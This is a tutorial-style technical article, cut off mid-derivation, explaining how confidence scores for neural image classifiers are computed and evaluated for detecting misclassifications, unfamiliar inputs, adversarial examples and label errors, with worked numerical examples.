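# Confidence scores as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, adversarial examples and mislabelled images

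## Confidence scores and the problems they are asked to find

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from a large collection of labelled pictures called the training data. A confidence score is a number that accompanies each prediction and is higher when a user should trust the prediction more. A hospital, for example, could act on a classifier's high-scoring predictions and pass the rest to a radiologist.

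Researchers usually judge a confidence score by how well it predicts whether a classification is correct. They also use these scores to detect images unlike anything in the training data, images altered to fool the classifier, and mistakes in a dataset's labels. Whether one score can do all of this depends on how the classifier computes it and what each task requires.

### From logits to a threshold

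For each picture the network computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive values that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts cat, the class with the largest value, and that value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which some papers call the softmax response. MSP has been the usual baseline confidence score since *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on images, text and speech.

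Softmax values look like probabilities, and there is some reason to read them that way. *The Bayesian Confidence (BACON) Estimator for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) credits this reading to Bridle, who noted that the outputs of a network trained with a negative log-likelihood loss serve "in aggregate" as probability estimates. (This loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the labelled class, so it is large when the network gives the label a low probability.) But values that work as probabilities in aggregate may not be reliable for a single picture. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest change in one logit can change the result considerably. For example, raising the cat logit from 5 to 7 increases the MSP from 0.936 to 0.991. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, its MSP averaged 91%.

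To act on a score, a user needs a threshold. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write the rule for a classifier with prediction $\hat{y}(x)$ and confidence score $g(x)$ essentially as follows:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{y}(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{withhold} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An uncertainty score is a confidence score with the sign reversed, so the user withholds predictions when it is high. With either score, a threshold can only separate images whose scores differ. In an experiment in *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), a digit classifier received both digits and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets. It gave 5,644 images a confidence of 1, to within the computer's numerical precision, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters,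 which even the strictest possible threshold would accept.

### Four detection tasks

In misclassification detection, the test images come from the same source as the training data, and the score has to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Researchers check the score against what Jaeger and colleagues call the failure label, which is 1 if $\hat{y}(x) \neq y$ and 0 otherwise.

Detecting inputs far from the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, uses a different truth. An "outlier label" records where the picture came from, whether or not the classifier got it right. Often the outliers belong to classes that the network never saw, in which case every prediction about them is wrong and the two labels agree. They can also come apart. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and then meets an ape of a breed missing from its training data.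 It may well answer "ape". Is that picture an outlier for the detector to catch, or a success for it to leave alone? The failure label settles the matter and the outlier label does not. (Some authors speak of "off-manifold" inputs, which adds an assumption about where natural images lie in the space of all possible images.)

To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with a picture $x$ that the classifier gets right. The attacker then looks for a small change $\delta$, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier get $x + \delta$ wrong. The detector has to separate these altered pictures from untouched ones. Unlike ordinary misclassifications, adversarial examples are deliberate, and an attacker who knows about the confidence score can take it into account when choosing $\delta$.

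Label errors are mistakes in the dataset, so the picture may be ordinary and the model's prediction right even though the recorded label is wrong. Some pictures have more than one defensible label. For example, a photograph of a desk with a laptop on it could reasonably be labelled as either. To separate such cases from errors, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed each suspect picture to five paid workers, who could choose the recorded label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither.

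### Low confidence and confident disagreement

The detector treats low confidence as a sign that a picture is misclassified, unfamiliar or adversarial. It needs no labels to do this, so it can be used in a deployed system, where incoming pictures are unlabelled. Researchers do need the correct answers afterwards to measure how well it worked.

Label errors call for the opposite reading of the score, because a network's disagreement with a label is only weak evidence of an error unless the network is nearly certain of another class. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Empirical Confidence Estimates for Classification by Deep Neural Networks*, therefore looked for test images with high loss and low entropy. Entropy measures how widely the softmax values spread over the classes, so these are images for which the network gives a high probability to one class and almost none to the recorded label.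 All six examples they show either have a wrong label or could carry several.

A simpler score is the network's probability for the recorded label, which *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) calls self-confidence. A low score can mean that the network gives another class a high probability or that it spreads its probability over many classes. With 100 classes, an even spread gives the recorded label only 0.01. Northcutt and colleagues instead rank pictures by a margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. The margin is 0 for an even spread and at most 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 when another class gets 0.99.

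Four invented pictures illustrate how the two alarms work with an MSP threshold of 0.8. The label check flags a picture when its MSP is at least 0.8 and the prediction differs from the recorded label.

| Picture | Prediction (MSP) | Label on record | Low-confidence alarm | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat (0.99) | cat | silent | silent |
| Object of a class the network never saw | teapot (0.55) | none | flags it | cannot run |
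| Attacked photograph of a dog | toaster (0.98) | none | silent | cannot run |
| Wallaby | wallaby (0.99) | wombat | silent | flags it |

The threshold catches only the unfamiliar object. Raising it to 0.985 would also catch the attacked dog, but would withhold more ordinary pictures. Finlay and Oberman tested a classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and their figures imply that even a threshold of 0.8 would withhold more than a fifth of the normal test images. No threshold on the MSP helps with the wallaby. The network's prediction is correct and its high confidence is justified, so any rule that withheld this picture because of its score would also withhold the cat.

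Now suppose that the attacked photograph sits in a dataset under its true label, "dog". The label check flags it because its margin is at most 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. That is close to the wallaby's −0.98, even though the wallaby's label was wrong and here the network is wrong. A confident mistake by the network would look the same without an attacker. The label check alone detects only that the network and the label disagree, so someone still has to look at the picture to see which is wrong.

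The check also depends on the network's predictions being fairly independent of the labels being checked. A network trained on a wrong label may have memorised it, so *ObjectLab* (2023), a method for finding mislabelled images in object-detection data, uses only predictions on images held out of training. Holding images out does not help when the same mistake recurs throughout the dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 document images, found errors so frequent and systematic that a model learns the erroneous convention and is confident in the wrong labels.

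### Measuring how well a score detects

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. For example, if three correct predictions score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 and two wrong ones score 0.80 and 0.40, the correct prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.70 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50%, and a figure below 50% means that bad cases tend to score higher than good ones. For misclassification detection with the MSP, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes.

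AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 uses only the threshold that 95% of good cases pass, and reports the share of bad cases that also pass, so lower is better. If 950 of 1,000 ordinary pictures pass and so do 60 of 200 unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 30%. Finlay and Oberman ran a version of this test at 90%. An MSP threshold of about 0.46 kept 90% of ImageNet pictures, but it also let through 66% of pictures from COCO, a different photograph collection, and 75% of adversarially altered ones. That is a poor result for a filter that also rejects 10% of legitimate pictures.

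A risk-coverage curve shows how a classifier's error rate changes as it withholds its less confident predictions. Coverage is the share of pictures on which the classifier still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot the curve for a CIFAR-100 classifier with the MSP as its score. Risk is about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 at half coverage. On their 10,000 test pictures, the classifier makes roughly 2,900 errors when it answers everything and 300 when it answers only the more confident half. The withheld half therefore contains about 2,600 errors and 2,400 correct predictions. A perfect score would rank every error below every correct prediction, so risk would reach zero at a coverage of 0.71. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and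 lower is better.

People who search for label errors check the most suspicious pictures first and have time for only so many. Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the first $k$ pictures that are actually mislabelled. If 40 of the first 100 have wrong labels, precision at 100 is 40%. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 5,440 of the 50,000 labels in the ImageNet validation set were wrong, and had workers check the 5,440 top-ranked pictures. The workers rejected the recorded label as the single right answer for 2,916 of them, a precision of 54%. The same procedure on CIFAR-10 yielded 54 confirmed errors among 275 flagged pictures, or 20%. The lower precision may partly reflect how rare label errors are in CIFAR-10.

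The ImageNet figure also depends on what counts as an error. In 597 of the 2,916 cases, most workers saw both the recorded class and the suggested one, and in another 598 they reached no majority. In the remaining 1,721, most workers either preferred the suggested label or saw neither class. Counting only these as errors lowers precision to 32%.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, FPR95, the risk-coverage curve and precision among the top $k$ depend only on how a score ranks the images. Squaring every score, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.64, changes none of them. Calibration depends on the values themselves. A score is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions given a probability of 80% are correct.

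A confidence score can be well calibrated but useless for detection, or the reverse. If a classifier is right on 71% of pictures and gives every one a confidence of 0.71, the score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because it is the same for every picture. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on random noise shows the reverse. That confidence is unjustified, since noise has no correct digit, but real digits mostly scored even higher, and the MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

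Some errors, such as rounding, can worsen the ranking of confidence scores while barely affecting their calibration. When one logit exceeds the others by a wide margin, the computer rounds the softmax value to exactly 1, so images that had different scores become tied. This hardly changes the stated probability, since 0.99999999 is practically the same as 1. Jaeger and colleagues found this problem on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a type of network that is often very confident. Its AUROC for detecting misclassifications was 85.85% when they computed the softmax in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.90% in 64-bit.

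Whether a user needs good ranking or good calibration depends on how they use the score. To withhold the least certain 20% of predictions, they only need to sort a set of held-out pictures by score and find the cut-off. Jaeger and colleagues point out that no stage of this process requires calibration, and Geifman and colleagues likewise treat ranking as the core problem and calibration as a separate step with many effective solutions. Calibration matters when someone relies on the value itself, such as a doctor who sees "80%" beside a diagnosis and has to decide whether to order another test.

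## How the main scores are computed

A neural network classifies a picture in three steps, and a confidence score can use the numbers from any of them. First, most of the network turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features and written $h(x)$. The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the features, $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ holds learned weights and $b$ learned constants. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into the probabilities $p$.

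The last two steps both lose information. With 512 features and ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A score computed from features or logits can therefore separate pictures that have identical softmax values. Whether this helps depends on the task, because a difference unrelated to errors or unfamiliarity only adds noise.

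### Scores from the softmax values

The MSP keeps the largest softmax value and ignores how the rest of the probability spreads over the other classes. Entropy uses all the values:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

It is an uncertainty score. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$, when all $K$ classes have the same share. To see the difference from the MSP, take two predictions in a problem with five classes:

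| Score | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Collision entropy | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Guessing entropy | 1.4 | 2.0 |

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) defines and compares many scores, including collision entropy and guessing entropy. Collision entropy is $-\log \sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum is the chance that two labels drawn at random from $p$ agree. Guessing entropy is the average number of guesses needed to find the right class when trying classes from most to least probable.

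Another score in their comparison, generalized entropy, adds up $p^{\gamma}(1-p)^{\gamma}$ over the few largest probabilities, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A low $\gamma$ makes small probabilities count for more. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes more than half as much as a class with a probability of 0.5.

If softmax values were exact probabilities, both predictions in the table would be correct 60% of the time, and no score could predict correctness better than the MSP. Entropy can therefore improve misclassification detection only to the extent that the softmax values are wrong. There is more reason to prefer entropy for detecting unfamiliar pictures, because the split between 0.6 and 0.4 could come from an ordinary picture on the border between two classes, while the wide spread could come from a picture that fits none of them. In practice the two scores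 may rarely disagree. With two classes they always rank pictures identically, and when Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score equal to $\log K - H(p)$, its results closely followed those of the MSP.

Some benchmarks, including ImageNet, also count a prediction as correct if the label is among the five most probable classes. The corresponding confidence score is the sum of the five largest softmax values. Suppose a classifier gives one breed of dog a probability of 0.3 and four similar breeds a total of 0.65. Its MSP is low because the probability is spread over several breeds, but the sum is 0.95, which indicates high confidence that the breed is one of the five. The sum is useful only when there are many classes (in the table above, it would be 1 for both predictions).

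All these scores take almost no extra computation, since the network has to compute the softmax values anyway. They can be computed without the training data, even if a company provides only the probabilities and keeps the network private. They should suit misclassification detection best. They are also clearly useful for finding label errors, because the softmax gives a probability for the recorded label as well as for the predicted one.

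The case for using confidence scores is weaker for unfamiliar images than for mislabelled ones, because the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". It is weakest for adversarial examples, because many attacks work by raising the softmax value of a wrong class.

### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit is simply the largest $z_i$. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for detecting unfamiliar inputs, combines all the logits:

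$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

A low energy is meant to indicate a familiar picture, so the confidence score is $-E$. The sum in the energy is also the denominator of the softmax, so the softmax divides out the energy.

The logits (3, −5, −6) are each 6 less than the logits (9, 1, 0), so both sets give the same softmax values and an MSP of about 0.9995. Their maximum logits are 3 and 9, and their values of $-E$ are about 3.0 and 9.0. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but $-E$ values of 11.19 and 7.11.

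Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how the three scores are related:

$$-E(x) = \max_i z_i - \log \text{MSP}(x)$$

The maximum logit and $-E$ are almost equal when the MSP is close to 1. With ten classes, they differ by at most $\log 10$ (about 2.3).

Oddly, $-E$ can also rise when the classifier becomes less certain. In the earlier example, with logits 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, raising the dog logit from 2 to 5 leaves the classifier unable to choose between cat and dog. Its MSP falls from 0.936 to about 0.50, yet $-E$ rises from 5.07 to 5.70 and the maximum logit stays at 5. The rise is defensible for detecting unfamiliar pictures, because something that strongly resembles both a cat and a dog is hardly unfamiliar. But a score used to predict whether the answer is right should fall in this case.

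Liu and colleagues argue that familiar pictures have larger logits because training with the negative log-likelihood loss raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers the others. Since the largest logit dominates the energy, training pictures should end up with low energies. But the loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.0005 for both (9, 1, 0) and (3, −5, −6). Larger logits on familiar pictures are a side effect of training, so the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures may be small or absent in a given network. Liu and colleagues also propose creating the gap deliberately, by fine-tuning the network with a penalty on training pictures whose energy is too high and on a separate collection of outlier pictures whose energy is too low. The score then loses the advantage of working on an existing network without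 any outliers.

Logit scores may have another advantage when a dataset contains many similar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a hypothesis from earlier work that the MSP is then low for many familiar pictures, because the classifier splits the probability between classes that are hard to tell apart. For example, logits of (9, 9, 0) give an MSP of about 0.5, which could be mistaken for a sign of an unfamiliar input, but the maximum logit is still 9.

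A related method divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes the success of ODIN, an early detector of unfamiliar inputs, to this step, which it describes as bringing the softmax score back to the logits. That description is only partly true, because at a very high temperature the MSP ranks pictures by how far the largest logit lies above the average logit. This gap is about 5.67 for both (9, 1, 0) and (3, −5, −6), so the score still does not reflect the overall level of the logits.

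Logit scores take as little computation as softmax scores, and they avoid the ties that arise when a computer rounds softmax values to exactly 1. They require the logits themselves, because the probabilities don't preserve the logits' overall level. Logit scores are not probabilities, but a user can convert them into estimated probabilities that a prediction is correct, using the binning method that *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (Oberman, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) applies to several scores. The method sorts labelled pictures by score into bins of equal size and records the share of correct predictions in each bin. A new picture then receives the share recorded for its bin.

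These scores depend on the overall level of the logits, which is a reason to expect them to help detect unfamiliar inputs. This reason is weak for adversarial examples, because an attack that greatly increases a wrong class's logit also increases the maximum logit and usually $-E$. Neither score uses the recorded label, so neither can directly detect label errors.

### Disagreement between several predictions

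A user can also obtain several predictions for the same picture and check whether they agree. An ensemble produces them with several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass over the same picture zeroes a different selection of values and gives a slightly different prediction.

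Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the softmax values from $M$ passes or networks, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The variance score averages the spread of each class's probability:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(p_i^{(m)} - \bar{p}_i\right)^2$$

Mutual information compares the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

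Variance and mutual information are both uncertainty scores. Suppose a two-class classifier makes two passes over each of two pictures. For the first picture, both passes give (0.5, 0.5). For the second, one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the MSP and the entropy of the average are the same for both pictures. The variance is 0 for the first picture and 0.16 for the second, and the mutual information is 0 for the first and 0.37 for the second.

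Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why the distinction between entropy and mutual information matters. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous however much data the network has seen, so the best possible answer is an even split, which has high entropy but low mutual information. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data do not determine the answer, as with a picture unlike anything in them. The passes may then give confident but conflicting answers. Mutual information measures this epistemic uncertainty separately from the aleatoric kind.

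Smith and Gal also show that variance, which researchers had used mainly because it worked, approximates mutual information. Replacing $\log p$ with $p - 1$ in the formula for $I$ gives $K$ times the variance, which is 0.32 for the second picture, compared with an exact mutual information of 0.37. Oberman and colleagues instead compute the covariance matrix, which records how the outputs for different classes vary together, and take its 2-norm. This norm is the variance in the direction in which the outputs vary most, and it is also 0.32 for the second picture.

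These scores take much more computation than scores computed from a single prediction. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier run 50 dropout passes per picture, and Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, say that test time typically increases by a factor of 100. An ensemble of five networks requires five times the training as well as five passes. Dropout avoids the extra training, but Mandelbaum and Weinshall could not use it on one of their networks because they had trained that network without dropout.

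Dropout also requires choosing a rate, the share of internal values set to zero. If the rate is too low, the passes barely differ. Oberman and colleagues found that a rate of 0.005 gave an almost uninformative score on ImageNet, while 0.02 gave a useful one. Smith and Gal rely on a theoretical justification for dropout that treats the passes as approximate samples from all the networks compatible with the training data. Oberman and colleagues say this interpretation has since been retracted, but they keep the method because it works in practice.

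Disagreement scores miss any error that all the passes or networks share. If every member of an ensemble has learned from the same data to associate snow with wolves, they will all classify a husky in the snow as a wolf, with a variance near zero. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If that prediction is (0.99, 0.01), the limit is 0.056. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that pushes the network towards a confident wrong answer therefore lowers the mutual information as a side effect.

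Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a natural use for these scores. They might also detect adversarial examples if, as Smith and Gal hypothesise, such images lie outside the region where natural images occur. Their use for detecting ordinary misclassifications depends on how many of the errors come from a lack of data. For example, a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is likely to be misread, but mutual information does not help detect the error. For finding label errors, the average prediction matters more than the disagreement, because it should be less erratic than a single prediction and therefore a better check on the recorded label.

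### Distance from the training data

Distance scores compare a new picture's features directly with those of the training pictures. The simplest is the distance from $h(x)$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training set, negated so that a smaller distance gives higher confidence. This score does not depend on the labels or the classifier's answer, so a picture near many training pictures gets a high score even if half of those neighbours are cats and half are dogs.

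Mandelbaum and Weinshall bring in the labels. They find the $k$ nearest training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_k$, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and compute what share of them supports the prediction $\hat{y}$, giving closer neighbours more weight:

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j = \hat{y}} e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x_j)\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x_j)\rVert}}$$

Say the classifier predicts "cat" and the three nearest neighbours are two cats at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. The cats contribute $2 \times 0.368$ and the dog 0.135, so $D$ is about 0.84.

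If the picture moves so that the distances become 11, 11 and 12, every term shrinks by the same factor and $D$ is still 0.84. The score has the same form as a softmax, with distances in place of logits, so it does not depend on the overall distance, just as a softmax does not depend on the overall level of the logits. If all the neighbours are cats, $D$ is 1 no matter how far away they are.

The Trust Score, introduced by Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, asks whether a nearest-neighbour classifier would support the prediction. It has a preparation step and a scoring step:

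1. For each class, measure the distance from every training picture to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same class. Discard the fraction $\alpha$ of pictures for which this distance is largest, since these isolated pictures may be outliers.
2. For a new picture, find the distance $d_{\text{pred}}$ to the nearest remaining picture of the predicted class, and the distance $d_{\text{other}}$ to the nearest remaining picture of any other class. The score is

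$$\text{Trust}(x) = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

If an input is at distance 2 from the nearest cat and 4 from the nearest picture of another class, a prediction of "cat" has a Trust Score of 2 and a prediction of the other class has a score of 0.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. Because the score is a ratio, distances of 20 and 40 also give 2, so, like $D$, it doesn't measure how far away both classes are.

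Jiang and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and chose $\alpha$ by testing several values on held-out data. On larger datasets they skipped the method's first step and still obtained reasonable results. Distances can be measured on pixels or on the output of any layer, and this choice matters more. They found that later layers generally work better and that the score works less well when the number of dimensions is high.

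The Trust Score has a theoretical guarantee that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Where the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is often wrong, so a high score does not ensure that the prediction is correct.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual training pictures with a summary of each class. It rests on the assumption that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, which is densest at its centre and elliptical in shape. If $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the confidence score is

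$$\text{Maha}(x) = \max_{c} \; -\left(h(x) - \mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(x) - \mu_c\right)$$

This score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class centre, after rescaling each direction by how much the features normally vary along it. If a picture lies 2 units from the nearest centre in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, the rescaled squared distance is $(2/2)^2 = 1$, which is unremarkable. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.5, the rescaled squared distance is $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.

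Unlike $D$ and the Trust Score, Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture is from everything the network has learned, but it does not use the classifier's prediction. If the features lie close to the centre for dogs and the classifier predicts "cat", the score is still high. A picture midway between two neighbouring centres can also get a high score, although its class is in doubt.

The resources these methods need differ mainly in what a user has to store. For 50,000 training pictures with 512 features each, a nearest-neighbour method stores 25.6 million numbers and, in its simplest form, compares each new picture with all of the training pictures. Mandelbaum and Weinshall report that they could discard 95% of this data without losing performance. They estimate that combining this reduction with an approximate search would require at most 5 million operations per test picture for a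 million training pictures with 1,000 features each, which is comparable to or less than a pass through a small modern network.

Mahalanobis distance for ten classes needs only the ten centres and one matrix, about 267,000 numbers in total. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that earlier researchers had numerical problems with it at 1,000 classes.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall can compute $D$ for any network, but they state that it needs a small change in training to perform at its best. One version adds a loss that pulls the features of same-class pictures together and pushes those of different classes at least a set distance apart. The other trains the network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. A distance score depends on the quality of the features, and training a network purely to classify does not require the distances between similar pictures to be meaningful.

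$D$ and the Trust Score are the best candidates in this group for detecting misclassifications, because they compare the prediction with the labels of nearby training images. Mahalanobis distance and the plain nearest-neighbour distance are better candidates for detecting unfamiliar inputs. $D$ could also check for label errors if the recorded label replaced $\hat{y}$. The user would have to exclude the image being checked from the training set, because it is at distance 0 from itself and would support its own label.

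How well a Trust Score might detect adversarial examples depends on whether it measures distance in pixel space or feature space. A slight change to the pixels leaves an image close to its original neighbours in pixel space, so a Trust Score computed there could reveal that the prediction is wrong. But Smith and Gal caution that pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Distance in feature space is a more meaningful measure of similarity, but the attack has changed the features and may have moved them close to those of the wrong class.

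### Reconstruction error and gradients

Another score based on the features measures how well they fit the pattern of the training features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the training features vary most. These directions define a flat surface through the average feature vector, and the reconstruction error is the distance from a new picture's features to that surface. The error does not depend on position along the surface, so a picture whose features are far from the average but still on the surface has zero error.

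Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that the error grows with the length of the feature vector, which is another weakness because familiar pictures tend to have longer vectors. If the average is zero, a familiar picture whose vector has length 20 and lies at 5° to the surface has an error of 1.74. An unfamiliar picture whose vector has length 8 and lies at 10° has an error of only 1.39, so it looks more normal. Dividing the error by the length corrects this, giving 0.09 for the familiar picture and 0.17 for the unfamiliar one.

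Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also test a newer version based on a 2025 paper by Fang and colleagues. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and then applies PCA to a measure of similarity between pictures, $\exp(-\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\hat{h}$ and $\hat{h}'$ are the scaled features of two pictures and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In effect this fits a curved surface instead of a flat one, so it can detect a picture in the hollow of a curve, which a flat surface would miss because it passes straight through the hollow. However, computing the score exactly requires comparing each new picture with the training pictures, as in a nearest-neighbour method. Both versions are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, and neither uses the prediction or the label.

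Other scores combine features with logits. Nearest Neighbor Guidance, for example, multiplies a picture's $-E$ by a factor based on its nearest training pictures. This factor is the average, over those neighbours, of each neighbour's own $-E$ times the cosine of the angle between its feature vector and the picture's. If a picture has large logits but no similar neighbours, the small factor greatly reduces its score. The method should therefore work well on unfamiliar inputs that a network classifies with unjustified confidence.

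Gradient scores measure how strongly an output or a loss would respond to a small change in the network's weights or in the picture. *confident nn*, the code that accompanies Finlay and Oberman's paper, includes the size of a gradient among its scores, next to softmax entropy and dropout variance. GradNorm, one of the scores in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, measures how sensitive the gap between the prediction and an even spread over all classes is to small changes in the last layer's weights. For the weights $W$, with the absolute values of the gradient added up, it reduces to a product:

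$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \left(\sum_{d} |h_d(x)|\right) \left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left|p_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\right|\right)$$

The first factor in GradNorm is the total size of the features, and the second is the distance of the softmax values from an even spread. The second factor is 1.33 for both the logits (9, 1, 0) and the logits (3, −5, −6), so GradNorm separates the two pictures only if their features differ in total size. Computed this way, the score needs only one forward pass. A gradient with respect to the pixels also needs a backward pass through the whole network.

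GradNorm could plausibly detect unfamiliar inputs if their features are smaller or their softmax values flatter than those of familiar pictures. An adversarial example with large features and a confident wrong prediction would score as high as an ordinary picture.

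## Predicting whether a classification is correct

Researchers usually test a confidence score first on how well it detects misclassifications. One detailed study of this task began as Finlay and Oberman's *Empirical Confidence Estimates* and went through four versions in 2019 and 2020. The last version, by Oberman and colleagues, focuses on converting any score into a probability that the prediction is correct.

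### Sorting pictures into bins

Oberman and colleagues estimate one probability per picture, the probability that the classifier's first choice is right, instead of a calibrated probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They use the binning method described earlier, recording the share of correct predictions in each equal-sized bin on half of the labelled test pictures and checking those shares on the other half. Only the order of the scores matters, so the method works equally well with scores on different scales, such as MSP, entropy and dropout variance.

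The recorded shares are estimates, and their accuracy depends on the number of pictures per bin. Half of the ImageNet validation set is 25,000 pictures, which gives 20 bins of 1,250. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the recorded share will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points. With 100 bins of 250 pictures, the typical error is 2.5 points. For a guarantee, Oberman and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in a bin of $n$ pictures is no more than

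$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,250 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is 3.8 points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of correct predictions. On ImageNet, the ECE of most scores was about 1% with 20 bins and 2% with 100 bins, roughly what chance alone would produce.

Their main illustration uses ResNet-152, which classifies 78.3% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they binned its predictions by MSP, the accuracy was 99.5% in the most confident bin and 21.1% in the least confident one.

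Entropy should also predict errors, because it is an estimate of the loss. Computing the loss $-\log p_y$ of a new picture requires its label, but the softmax values are enough to compute an average. If class $i$ is the right label with probability $p_i$, the loss is $-\log p_i$ with that probability, and averaging over the classes gives the entropy. For the earlier cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the entropy is 0.27. The actual loss is 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and 4.07 if it shows a fox. A confident mistake therefore has low entropy and a high loss, which is the combination Finlay and Oberman used to search for wrong labels.

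### Brier score and expected odds ratio

To compare scores after binning, Oberman and colleagues use the Brier score, the average of $(q - c)^2$. Here $q$ is the probability from the picture's bin, and $c$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \sum_i w_i(\bar{p}-p_i)^2 + \sum_i w_i(p_i-\hat{p}_i)^2$$

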